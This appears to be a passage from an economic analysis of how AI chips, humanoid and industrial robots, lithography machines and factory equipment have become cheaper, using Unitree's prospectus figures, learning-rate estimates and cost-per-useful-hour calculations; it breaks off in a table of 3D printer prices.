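Logic dies make up only about 13% of an AI chip's component cost, so making them 10% cheaper lowers the total by about 1.3%. A design that gets 10% more speed from the same parts lowers the cost of each operation by about 9% (1 − 1/1.1).

| Change to the design | Fall in component cost per operation |
|---|---|
| Die costs 10% less | 1.3% |
| Die costs nothing | 13% |
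| Whole chip runs 10% faster | 9% |
| Arithmetic runs 10% faster, but the chip waits for memory 40% of the time | 5.5% |

Even a free die would save no more than making the whole chip 15% faster, so designers who shrink a circuit usually fill the space with more circuits. If a unit takes up 10% less area, 11% more of them fit on the same silicon. OpenAI used the area it saved on Jalapeño to add computing power. The extra units help only if memory can supply them with data fast enough.

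Cheaper design work matters most for chips that sell in small numbers. If Nvidia spreads $10 billion of research and development over five million GPUs (an illustrative number), the cost is $2,000 per GPU. Halving it would save $1,000 per GPU, about 3% of the $34,000 that an H100 cost in 2022. If a custom chip costs $500 million to design and 50,000 are made, the design cost is $10,000 per chip, and halving it would save $5,000. Either maker could keep the saving as profit, so buyers would gain only if competition forced prices down.

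Shorter design times let buyers get better chips sooner. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a chip that arrives nine months early gives buyers about 23% more computing per dollar than they would otherwise have had at that date. That is a larger gain than most of the circuit improvements that OpenAI reported, but it happens only once unless each later generation also arrives sooner after the previous one.

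If every generation took 23 months instead of 32 and brought the same improvement, progress would be 39% faster. But each generation would probably bring a smaller improvement unless factories and memory makers also sped up, because a design that is ready nine months earlier may have to use an older manufacturing process and older memory.

### Where the past gains came from

Dally gave the most useful breakdown for judging how much automated design contributed to the long fall in the price of computing. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, he explained how Nvidia had made a single chip about a thousand times faster at AI in ten years.

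| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| More powerful instructions, such as multiplying whole grids of numbers | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.0 |

By this account, manufacturing contributed only about an eighth of the doublings, and choices about architecture and number formats contributed nearly all the rest. But the factors measure speed per chip, not per dollar, and the prices of Nvidia's best chips rose a lot over the period.

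The split between manufacturing and architecture also depends partly on how the credit is assigned. The H100, the chip at the end of the period, has about 11 times as many transistors as the chip at the start. Smaller transistors made room for the circuits that carry out the more powerful instructions. Without them, Nvidia would have had to leave out most of those circuits, even if it had had the same ideas. The factors multiply and each depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Dally gives most of it to the kind of work that Nvidia does itself and little to the factories it hires.

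Automated design has no line in the table because it contributed to all four. Engineers used synthesis software to build the new arithmetic circuits, placement software to fit them onto the silicon, and verification software to make sure that tens of billions of transistors worked together. The chips wouldn't exist without automated design, so we can't measure its contribution as a percentage of their speed. The whole thousandfold gain depended on it, but the gain also depended on lithography machines, so we can't credit all of it to either one.

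Automated design also means that the estimate of roughly five doublings of performance for each doubling of chip research may be too high. Bloom and colleagues measured research by how many people the money could hire, which leaves out how much more those people could do with better software. If each researcher's productivity rose 20% a year, as SemiAnalysis estimates for design, then effective research grew about 25% a year instead of 6.7% (in natural logarithms), and each doubling of it brought about 1.4 doublings of performance. That is not far above the level at which a loop slows down. This is an extreme case, because much of the research was on manufacturing, where design software helps less.

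The right number for a forecast depends on why the software improved. If it improved because computers became faster, AI researchers would get the same help from each new generation of chips, and 5 is still a fair estimate for the loop as a whole. If it improved because Synopsys, Cadence and university researchers spent decades developing better methods, their work should count as research too, and 5 is too high. Both are surely true to some extent, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

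Recent progress would be easier to measure. A company could run the code for one chip through design software from 2016 and from 2026, using a manufacturing process that both versions support. The difference in speed, power and area would come from better synthesis, placement and routing. The test would miss architectures that designers tried only because software made them quick to test, and Frostbite suggests that these could matter more than smaller adders.

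## What robots have cost

Better chip design can lower only part of a robot's cost. To see how quickly whole robots have become cheaper, we need records of what makers spent and what buyers paid. The price record for industrial arms covers decades, but detailed accounts for humanoids cover only three years.

### Industrial arms

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that industrial robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or 4.5% a year. After adjustment for quality, they fell by about 80%, or 10% a year. The quality-adjusted fall is much faster than the 1.5 to 3% a year that Smil considers normal for costs outside electronics, but less than half as fast as the fall in the price of 32-bit computing, which has been about 24% a year.

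Dividing the unadjusted price by the adjusted price gives a measure of quality. Dividing 0.5 by 0.2 shows that a typical arm in 2005 was 2.5 times as good as one in 1990, an improvement of about 6% a year. *Measuring Robot Quality* uses the same method for Japan from 1990 to 2018, with three ways of calculating the unadjusted price, and finds that quality improvement slowed significantly. A forecaster who extended the 80% fall into later decades would therefore probably predict too large a fall.

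Price trends also differed between types of robot arm. *Robots and Employment*, another study of Japan, finds that welding robots became much cheaper, which particularly helped makers of cars and other vehicles because they use so many. The study's price index for each industry keeps the original mix of robots fixed, so a switch from expensive robots to cheap ones doesn't count as a fall in price.

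To get a learning rate from these prices, we also need to know how much cumulative output grew. The table shows the learning rate for two illustrative growth rates between 1990 and 2005.

| Growth in cumulative output | Learning rate from unadjusted prices | Learning rate from quality-adjusted prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 35% | 64% |
| 6 times | 24% | 46% |

ARK's 50% learning rate for industrial robots seems less surprising next to the last column. But as with isopropyl alcohol, slow growth in output may exaggerate the learning rate. If cumulative output tripled, and cheaper electronics and other outside progress caused half the fall in quality-adjusted prices, the true learning rate was about 40% rather than 64%.

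Recent prices are no clearer. ARK puts the average price in 2022 at about $23,000, while the International Federation of Robotics' latest market value implies roughly $33,000. The two figures may include different things or cover different mixes of robots. Because estimates of today's average price differ this much, no precise learning rate for arms is credible.

### Unitree's humanoids

Unitree (宇树科技), a company in Hangzhou, shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other maker. It had to disclose its costs when it applied to sell shares in Shanghai. The table uses figures from its share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). Each unit cost is a product line's cost divided by the number of its robots sold.

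| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Four-legged robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 44% | 52% | 57% |

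At 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $84,000 to $23,000. Robotics & Automation News gives slightly higher figures of $85,000 and $25,000, and treats the fall as a sign that humanoids are following solar panels and electric cars. But the cost of making each robot fell only 16%, from about $10,300 to $8,600. Lower costs account for about 12,000 yuan of the 427,000-yuan drop in the average price. The other 97% was a reduction in Unitree's gross profit per robot.

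Unitree's profit margin on humanoids fell by 24 percentage points, although its margin across the whole company rose from 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The overall margin rose because four-legged robots became more profitable, and because humanoids, which still had the higher margin, grew from 2% of sales to 52%. *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (扶, 2026), which reports the 44% and 60% figures, attributes the increase to Unitree's price cuts.

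扶 also reports that the unit cost of four-legged robots fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 yuan in the third quarter of 2025. The average for all of 2025 was 13,100 yuan.

### How a smaller robot can look like learning

The five humanoids that Unitree sold in 2023 were early versions of the full-size H1. In May 2024, Unitree introduced the G1, a medium-size robot that costs less to build and soon became its best-selling humanoid. The average cost of a humanoid fell partly because customers were buying this smaller machine.

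Suppose an H1 always costs 100,000 yuan to build and a G1 always costs 50,000. If H1s made up 60% of sales in one year and 20% in the next, the average cost would fall from 80,000 yuan to 60,000, even though neither model became cheaper to build. The actual average cost fell by almost exactly this much between 2024 and 2025.

Unitree also saved money on each model, according to its finance chief, Wang Feng, who credited cheaper production and purchasing (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). We would need the cost of the H1 and the G1 in each year to separate these savings from the change of model. An index with a fixed mix of models, like the one for Japanese arms, would then show how much the company had learned.

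Even without those figures, we can calculate the learning rate that each measure implies. Unitree made 9 humanoids in 2023, 545 in 2024 and 5,716 in 2025. The table uses cumulative production at the end of each year.

| Measure | Doublings | Fall | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid price, 2023–2025 | 9.4 | 72% | 13% |
| Humanoid unit cost, 2023–2025 | 9.4 | 16% | 2% |
| Humanoid unit cost, 2024–2025 | 3.5 | 23% | 7% |
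| Four-legged unit cost, 2023–2025, if Unitree had made none before 2023 | 3.5 | 39% | 13% |
| Four-legged unit cost, 2023–2025, if it had already made 10,000 | 1.8 | 39% | 24% |

The 2% estimate is unreliable because five early robots are too few for a baseline. The 7% estimate is better, but it comes from comparing only two years. If costs vary randomly by about 10% a year, as in the earlier forecasting example, its 95% range is 2 to 12%. That range covers only random variation, and removing the effect of the smaller model would lower the estimate further.

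The 7% estimate could also be too low because humanoids share some parts with Unitree's four-legged robots, so Unitree already had experience with those parts before it sold a humanoid. If we count joints instead of robots, with 12 in each four-legged robot and 24 in each humanoid, cumulative production since the start of 2023 doubled only about twice between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The implied learning rate then rises to 12%.

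The evidence for Wright's law is stronger for four-legged robots, because Unitree has sold thousands of them every year. But the mix of models sold also changed. In 2024 the Go2, a cheap consumer model, made up more of the sales, while sales of larger industrial models later grew and raised the margin. A learning rate of 13 to 24% is plausible, which includes the 20% that many forecasters assume for humanoids.

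If Unitree's humanoid output doubled ten more times, to about 6.4 million robots, the unit cost would fall to about 28,600 yuan ($4,000) at a learning rate of 7%, or 6,600 yuan ($930) at 20%. Both figures are low because the G1 is already cheap to build. Dorr's forecast of a robot costing less than $10,000 has come true for small humanoids, at least in production cost, without robots building them.

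### What unit cost leaves out

Unit cost doesn't include research. Unitree spent 50 million yuan on research in 2023 and 145 million in 2025, but it sold nine times as many robots in 2025. Research spending per robot sold therefore fell from about 16,000 yuan to 5,100. This saving of nearly 11,000 yuan is almost as large as the fall in the unit cost of a humanoid. It doesn't depend on learning, because it comes from dividing a fixed cost among more customers.

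UBTech, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, with a gross margin of 54.6%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Ubtech and Unitree Financials Highlight China’s Humanoid Shift*. That works out at 760,000 yuan per robot and a unit cost of about 345,000 yuan, more than five times Unitree's. UBTech sells to car factories, warehouses and other industrial users. An average cost for the industry would be of little use, because it would fall if Unitree's sales grew faster than UBTech's, even if both companies' costs stayed the same.

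The newest industry figure is an estimate by the research firm GGII, reported by 扶, that the average humanoid cost 100,000 yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 33% less than in 2025. This figure calls for caution because the average doesn't show how much of the fall came from smaller robots.

### Price cuts in 2026

Prices fell again in 2026. On April 30, Unitree launched a two-armed humanoid starting at 26,900 yuan ($3,800), and Booster Robotics was selling its K1 from 29,900 yuan. Noetix had already introduced a cheaper humanoid, Bumi, in October 2025 for 9,998 yuan ($1,400), and sold the first 500 in two days. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has mentioned an eventual price of three or four thousand yuan.

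Bumi is 94 centimetres tall and weighs 12 kilograms. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions would weigh 96 kilograms, by the scaling rule Brooks relies on. At Bumi's price per kilogram, it would cost about 80,000 yuan ($11,300). That would be cheap for a full-size humanoid, but the larger robot's motors would have to carry much more weight, so its price per kilogram might well be higher.

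With a gross margin of 63%, Unitree could have cut its average humanoid price by more than half in 2025 and still covered its production costs. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was 68% higher than a year earlier, but profit excluding one-off items fell 53%, which 宇树科技 attributes to rapidly growing expenses. It also warns that weaker demand for rented robots could set off a price war.

Rents have fallen even faster than prices. 扶 reports that companies could charge up to 10,000 yuan a day for a humanoid in 2025, when few were available, but only 800 to 1,500 yuan in May 2026. At the 2025 rent, a robot bought at Unitree's average price would have paid for itself in 17 days. Rents that high could not last once robots were easy to get, so their fall reflects the end of a shortage and has little to do with the cost of building robots.

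Second-hand prices matter more to anyone deciding whether to buy, because rapidly falling prices raise the cost of owning a robot bought today. Early humanoids such as the research version of the H1 and Fourier's GR-1 sold for 300,000 to 800,000 yuan, but by May 2026 they were worth 30,000 to 60,000. A buyer who pays 500,000 yuan and resells for 50,000 two years later has spent a net 450,000 yuan, even if the robot still works well.

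### Where the money goes

Materials and parts made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, direct labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. Workers did most of the assembly by hand, and the company's machinery had cost only 13 million yuan in total, less than 1% of that year's sales. Thompson objected to the Liberty ship studies on the grounds that new equipment explained much of the apparent learning. That objection therefore barely applies to Unitree's own workshops, though it may still apply to the suppliers that cut and cast its parts.

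Labour costs show the clearest sign of learning. Averaged over all robots sold, direct labour costs fell from about 3,900 yuan per robot in 2023 to 1,900 in 2025, even though humanoids, which have more joints, made up a growing share of sales. If we ignore robots made before 2023, the implied learning rate is about 17%, similar to the rates for labour in wartime factories. The calculation is rough, because some of that labour went into parts that Unitree sold separately.

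But assembly labour is now only 8% of a robot's cost, so halving it again would save 4%, and having robots do all the assembly for free would save 8%. For robots to become radically cheaper, automation would also have to cut costs in the factories that make their parts.

The table shows how Unitree divided its spending on purchased materials and parts.

| What Unitree bought | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
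| Mechanical parts, such as machined and cast metal | 40% | 51% |
| Electronic components, such as chips and circuit boards | 32% | 22% |
| Electrical parts, such as batteries and wires | 22% | 22% |
| Everything else, including raw metal and packaging | 6% | 5% |

Electronic components made up 22% of Unitree's purchases, or about 18% of its production costs. Better chip design could therefore cut the cost of building a robot by at most about 18%, and in practice by far less. Electronics' share fell partly because Unitree had stocked up on components in 2022 and partly because its newer models need fewer of them.

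Unitree reports that the market prices of its main materials stayed broadly stable, so most of its savings must have come from elsewhere. It designs and assembles its own motors, reducers, joint units and laser sensors, which avoids paying another company's profit on each. It also removed unneeded connectors and circuits from its electronics, and designed outer shells that double as the robot's frame. Larger orders brought some discounts.

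Other makers have cut costs in different ways. Fourier has released a sensor that costs less than 5,000 yuan and measures force in six directions, and 扶 reports that joint units have become about 50% cheaper overall. Chinese suppliers have replaced imported planetary roller screws, precision parts that turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Noetix makes Bumi small and uses a lot of composite material.

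Several of these savings can happen only once, such as when a company stops buying motors from an outside supplier or replaces an imported screw with a domestic one. But a better way to machine a gear or inspect a motor can lead to further improvements. Cost records that cover only a short period mix the two kinds of saving, which is another reason early learning rates may be too high.

Which parts cost the most depends on the robot's design. *财务数据背后，谁在掌握利润分配权* gives a Huaxi Securities forecast that in 2030 roller screws will make up 19% of the value of a humanoid's parts, motors 16%, reducers 13%, and force and motion sensors 13%. Unitree's joints use a motor and a planetary reducer, a gearbox in which small gears circle a central one. A robot that uses these rotating joints throughout doesn't need roller screws to move its limbs. Choosing a different joint can therefore cut costs more than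 years of gradual improvements to roller screws would.

Suppliers also have less profit to give up than Unitree. The 374 Chinese companies that investors classify as humanoid-robot stocks had an average gross margin of about 24% in the first nine months of 2025, although many of them mainly make other products. If a typical parts maker has a similar margin, it can't halve its prices unless its costs fall too.

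### What the robots can do

A lower price matters less if the robot can't do the job. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what robots could do without human control in February 2026. They chose 14 tasks and judged the best available robot, humanoid or not, at each.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses, inspecting things underwater |
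| Limited real-world trials | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

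The robots in commercial use are not humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary arm that picks and stows goods at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot, Stretch, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like these succeed more than 99% of the time.

Humanoids do worse. In an hour-long unedited demonstration, a robot from the American company Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. A G1, which sells for about $13,500, watered plants at more than half human speed but poured water on leaves and the floor. The humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs for the battery maker CATL may be an exception. CATL claims they are 99% reliable and work at human speed.

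Rivière and Denain consider speed less of an obstacle than transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects and places it hasn't trained on. A robot from the start-up Physical Intelligence can open a lock with a key, but the company hasn't shown it opening a different lock. The company has made more progress with laundry. Its robots can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home they have never seen. They succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

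Robots' abilities are improving quickly, even without the sense of touch that Brooks considers essential for skilled hands. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision alone. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without them, but their average success rate across his challenges was only about 52%.

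Robots do much worse across a wide range of chores than in chosen demonstrations. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This figure matters to a forecaster who expects a humanoid to replace a housekeeper, but not to a company that folds towels for hotels, because the company needs only one task to work.

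### The cost of a useful hour

To compare robots of different prices and abilities, we can calculate what it costs to get as much work as a person does in an hour:

cost per useful hour = ((P + R) / T + E) / (s × q)

P is the robot's price, R is the cost of repairs over its life, T is the number of hours it works over its life, and E is the cost of electricity per hour. s is the robot's speed compared with a person's, and q is the share of its work it does correctly.

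1X's home humanoid is priced at $20,000. If a robot at that price lasts three years and works ten hours a day, it works 10,950 hours in total. Assuming repairs cost 10% of its price each year and electricity costs 5 cents an hour, each hour costs $2.42. If the robot moves at a quarter of human speed and gets 90% of its work right, it does 22.5% as much useful work per hour as a person, so the work a person does in an hour would cost about $10.80.

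The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Worse case | Cost per useful hour | Better case | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $53.00 | $10,000 | $5.50 |
| Lifetime | 1 year | $27.00 | 5 years | $7.50 |
| Hours of work a day | 4 | $26.60 | 20 | $5.50 |
| Speed compared with a person | 10% | $26.90 | 60% | $4.50 |
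| All four | | $838 | | $0.85 |

Halving the price saves about as much as doubling the hours worked, and raising the speed from 25% to 60% of human speed saves more than either. Robots have already achieved some of these improvements in narrow jobs. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. No humanoid has yet shown the same combination of speed, endurance and reliability across ordinary household work.

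Battery-powered robots have more trouble working long hours. Rivière and Denain report that even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots can last 10 to 20. They point out that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. But 20 hours of robot work equals only five hours of human work at a quarter of human speed, and two hours at a tenth.

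The calculation also assumes that nobody has to watch the robot. If a worker earning $20 an hour looked after ten robots, supervision would add $2 to each robot's hourly cost, and a useful hour would cost about $19.70 instead of $10.80. If the worker could look after only two, a useful hour would cost about $55. About $44 of that would be for supervision, and it would remain even if the robot were free and needed no repairs or electricity.

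A more expensive robot can therefore cost less per useful hour. Suppose a $400,000 Stretch unloads boxes for 16 hours a day over five years, at human speed and with 99% reliability. At the same repair rate, a useful hour costs about $21, excluding the wages of the employee who moves it between jobs. A household that wants its plants watered doesn't yet get any useful hours from a $13,500 G1 that keeps spilling water on the floor.

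## What factory equipment has cost

Making more robots would also require more factories and equipment, including the lithography machines that print chips and the machine tools that cut gears. Chipmaking is the clearest example of machines becoming far more expensive while their product becomes cheaper.

### The price of a lithography machine

Around 1980, memory chip makers had to choose between two ways of printing circuits. A projection aligner cost about $240,000 and exposed 40 wafers (discs of silicon) an hour. A stepper, which printed one small area of the wafer at a time, cost $600,000 and exposed 11 an hour, so it cost nine times as much per wafer of hourly capacity. But steppers left about one defect per square inch, compared with about four for aligners. According to Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, a stepper could therefore make a working memory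 chip for about a fifth of what it cost with an aligner.

The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, and only ASML makes them. Its High-NA machines have wider-angle optics that print finer detail. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 48 EUV machines sold that year, four of them High-NA. Tom's Hardware puts the revenue from all 48 at €11.6 billion. If the High-NA machines sold for about €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €232 million ($265 million).

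The last column below is each machine's price divided by the number of wafers it can expose in an hour. A modern 300 mm wafer counts as nine of the 100 mm wafers that steppers used, because it has nine times the area.

| Machine | Price | Wafers per hour | Price per unit of hourly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection aligner, about 1980 | $240,000 | 40 (100 mm) | $6,000 |
| Stepper, about 1980 | $600,000 | 11 (100 mm) | $55,000 |
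| Scanner, 2015 | $50–60 million | 200 (300 mm) | $31,000 |
| Earlier production EUV | $160–195 million | 160–170 (300 mm) | $120,000 |
| Standard EUV, 2025 average | $265 million | 220 (300 mm) | $134,000 |
| High-NA EUV | $380 million | 175 (300 mm) | $241,000 |

The 2015 scanner cost about 90 times as much as the stepper, but over 40% less per unit of capacity, even before adjusting for inflation. EUV pushed the cost per unit of capacity back up. But US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so after inflation a standard EUV machine still costs nearly 40% less per unit of capacity than the stepper did, and it prints far smaller features.

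Faster EUV machines haven't made capacity cheaper, because ASML charges for the extra speed. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described a "very strong correlation" between throughput and average price, according to *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). He said customers had been getting other improvements, such as sharper images, for free, and that ASML was now discussing how they might pay for those too.

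These prices are a poor guide to what the machines cost to build. ASML's gross margin was 52.8% in 2025, so if standard EUV machines earned the same margin, each cost about €110 million to make. ASML expects a margin of 56 to 60% in 2030. Raising the margin from 53% to 58% would increase prices by about 12% even if production costs stayed the same. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, describes ASML's plans as part of a wider round of price rises that also covers chip manufacturing, memory and packaging. ASML has no rival supplier. If it had one, competition could lower lithography prices a long way without any advance in technology.

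### How an expensive machine can make a cheap transistor

According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, the High-NA machine processes 175 wafers an hour and can print about 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area with a single exposure. The table compares it with a standard EUV machine, assuming each works for 35,000 hours, or five years at 80% use.

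| | Standard EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $265 million | $380 million |
| Wafers per hour | 220 | 175 |
| Exposures in 35,000 hours | 7.7 million | 6.1 million |
| Machine cost per exposure | $34 | $62 |
| Transistors per wafer (standard = 1) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Machine cost per transistor (standard = 1) | 1 | 0.62 |

Each exposure costs 80% more, but the machine cost per transistor falls by 38%. The advantage disappears if the finished chip has less than 1.8 times as many transistors. That could easily happen, since finer printing in a few layers doesn't shrink everything else on the chip.

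Chip makers can also get finer detail from a standard machine by exposing a layer two or three times. Two exposures cost $69 and three cost $103. A single High-NA exposure costs less than either if the machine runs at 175 wafers an hour, but the latest version reached 135 an hour in acceptance tests (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). At that speed an exposure costs $80, which is less than three standard exposures but $11 more than two. It would still be cheaper than two if the deposition and etching steps that go with the second exposure cost more than $11.

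This helps to explain why TSMC was long reluctant to buy the machines for production. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) argues that adoption now depends less on the optics than on whether chip makers can justify the cost. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 and to be fully ready by 2033 for larger masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that larger masks could raise the machines' output by 40%. That would cut the cost of the $80 exposure to about $57, less than the cost of two standard exposures.

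Lithography machines are expensive, but they account for little of the cost of a wafer. If a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures (an illustrative number), the machines add about $690 to its cost. TSMC charges $18,000 or more for a wafer made with its 3-nanometre process. The rest of that price covers hundreds of other steps, the machines that perform them, materials, the building and TSMC's profit.

### Rock's law

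The cost of a whole chip factory, or fab, has risen even more steadily than the price of lithography machines. Rock's law, which Moore attributed to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, predicts that the cost of a fab will double every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). According to SemiWiki, a fab cost about $4 million around 1970 and costs $10 to $20 billion or more today. The cost has therefore doubled about every four and a half years, or about every six years after inflation.

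Machines make up 70 to 80% of the cost of a fab, according to Quartz (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at more than $20 billion, including $4 to $6 billion for the structure. The fab's roughly 2,000 production machines work out at about $7.5 million each.

Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that labor costs $1.5 to $2 billion, so robots that did all of it for free would cut the cost of the fab by less than 10%. To save more, they would also have to lower the cost of building the 2,000 machines.

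Transistors kept getting cheaper despite Rock's law, because each new fab produced so many more of them. Companies also learned to share fabs. TSMC makes chips for many customers, so a chip designer that could never fill a $20 billion factory can still use part of one.

### Cost per transistor

Transistors get cheaper only if the number of working transistors on a wafer grows faster than the cost of the wafer. If the number doubles and the wafer costs 30% more, the cost per transistor falls by 35%. For decades, the cost per transistor fell by roughly this much with each generation of chips.

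Several sources date the end of that pattern to the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. *Cost of transistors* draws on figures that the chip designer Marvell showed investors in 2020. In those figures, the cost per gate stopped falling after 28 nanometres because wafer prices began to rise faster. Milind Shah of Google found the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

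Wafer prices have kept rising since. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports these estimates. The last column, added here, shows the increase in transistors per wafer needed to keep the cost per transistor the same.

| TSMC process | Price per wafer | Increase in transistors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $18,000–20,000 | |
| 2 nm | About $30,000 | 50–67% |
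| A16 (1.6 nm) | Up to $45,000 | Up to 50% |

SemiAnalysis estimated that the best version of the 3-nanometre process fitted 56% more transistors into the same area and cut the cost of each by about 15%, the weakest gain from a major new process in more than 50 years. Those figures imply that a wafer cost about a third more than before. Most designs would fit only about 30% more transistors into the same area, so each transistor would cost slightly more unless designers adapted.

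*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, is more pessimistic. It uses the firm's own model to estimate that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 with TSMC's 5-nanometre process to about $11 with its A16 process, although the A16 estimate ranges from the high single digits to the low teens.

Some people dispute that costs have stopped falling. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* covers an analyst's estimate that wafer prices more than tripled in ten years. One reader objected that a square millimetre now holds about 300 million transistors, up from 14 million at 28 nanometres. If the price tripled while density rose 21-fold, a transistor now costs about a seventh as much.

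But 300 million is close to the most that the process allows, and real chips contain memory and other circuits that pack less densely. Nvidia's H100, made with a slightly older process, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. That is seven times the 28-nanometre density, so each transistor would cost a little under half as much after a decade. Large chips also lose more of each wafer to defects. Even in this fairly hopeful calculation, the cost falls much more slowly than it once did, when the industry achieved a similar drop every few years.

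The price chip designers pay for a wafer includes TSMC's profit, so some of the price increase may reflect strong demand instead of harder manufacturing. AI computing still kept getting cheaper, mostly because Nvidia found better uses for its transistors.

### Ordinary machinery

Most of a robot's parts are made with more ordinary machines, such as lathes, presses and casting equipment. The prices that manufacturers charge for machine tools and general industrial machinery have risen over the decades, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics indexes. By contrast, the bureau's consumer price index for personal computers and related equipment fell 96% between December 1997 and August 2015, or about 17% a year.

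The gap is real, but the Bureau's quality adjustment can exaggerate it. When a new model replaces an old one, the Bureau often asks the maker how much the improvements cost to produce and subtracts that amount from the new price. Suppose a $110,000 lathe replaces a $100,000 one, and the new features cost $4,000. The index records a 6% price rise. If better control software also lets the new lathe work twice as fast, the price per unit of capacity has fallen by 45%, but the index doesn't count the extra speed if the software added nothing to production costs.

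The economist Robert Gordon tried to correct this in *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices* (1990), which compared machines by what they could do. He concluded that official figures had overstated the rise in US equipment prices by about 3% a year since the Second World War. Building on his work, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell found in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997) that the quality-adjusted price of equipment fell about 3.2% a year relative to the price of consumer goods between 1954 and 1990, or about two-thirds in total. They attributed roughly 60% of the growth in American output per hour to better and cheaper machines.

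Cummins and Violante (2002) extended Gordon's adjustments to 2000 in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the United States*. They estimated that the quality of equipment and software improved about 4% a year after the war and more than 6% a year in the 1990s, when companies were buying far more computers.

Neither average tells us how fast a lathe gets cheaper, because both include computers. Their effect on the average depends on their share of equipment spending:

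average fall = share × fall for computers + (1 − share) × fall for everything else

If equipment prices fall 3.2% a year on average and computer prices fall 20% a year, the price change for other equipment depends on computers' share of the total. The table shows that change for two illustrative shares.

| Computers' share of spending | Yearly fall due to computers | Yearly fall for other equipment | Other equipment after 20 years |
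|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 2.9% | 44% cheaper |
| 10% | 2 points | 1.3% | 23% cheaper |

Companies bought hardly any computers in the 1950s, so most of the early fall must have come from other machines. For recent decades, an average that includes computers is a poor guide to the cost of machine tools. Even the rate for other equipment partly reflects computing, since a modern lathe uses a computer to guide its cutting tool. Once that computer costs little compared with the motors, bearings and castings, further drops in its cost will hardly change the price of the lathe.

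A fall of 1 to 3% a year is close to the range that Smil considers normal outside electronics. Industrial arms got 10% cheaper a year between 1990 and 2005, after adjusting for quality. If robots kept getting cheaper at that rate and their factory equipment got 2% cheaper a year, after 20 years robots would cost 88% less and the equipment 33% less.

### 3D printers

One kind of factory equipment, the 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic, became cheap quickly. In 2002, the American company Stratasys sold its Dimension printer for about $30,000. In 2009, MakerBot sold a kit for a similar printer for $750, and by 2018 the Chinese company Creality was selling its Ender 3 for about $200.

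| Printer | Approximate price | Largest object it can print | Price per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratasys Dimension, 2002 | $30,000 | 12.6 litres | $2,400 |
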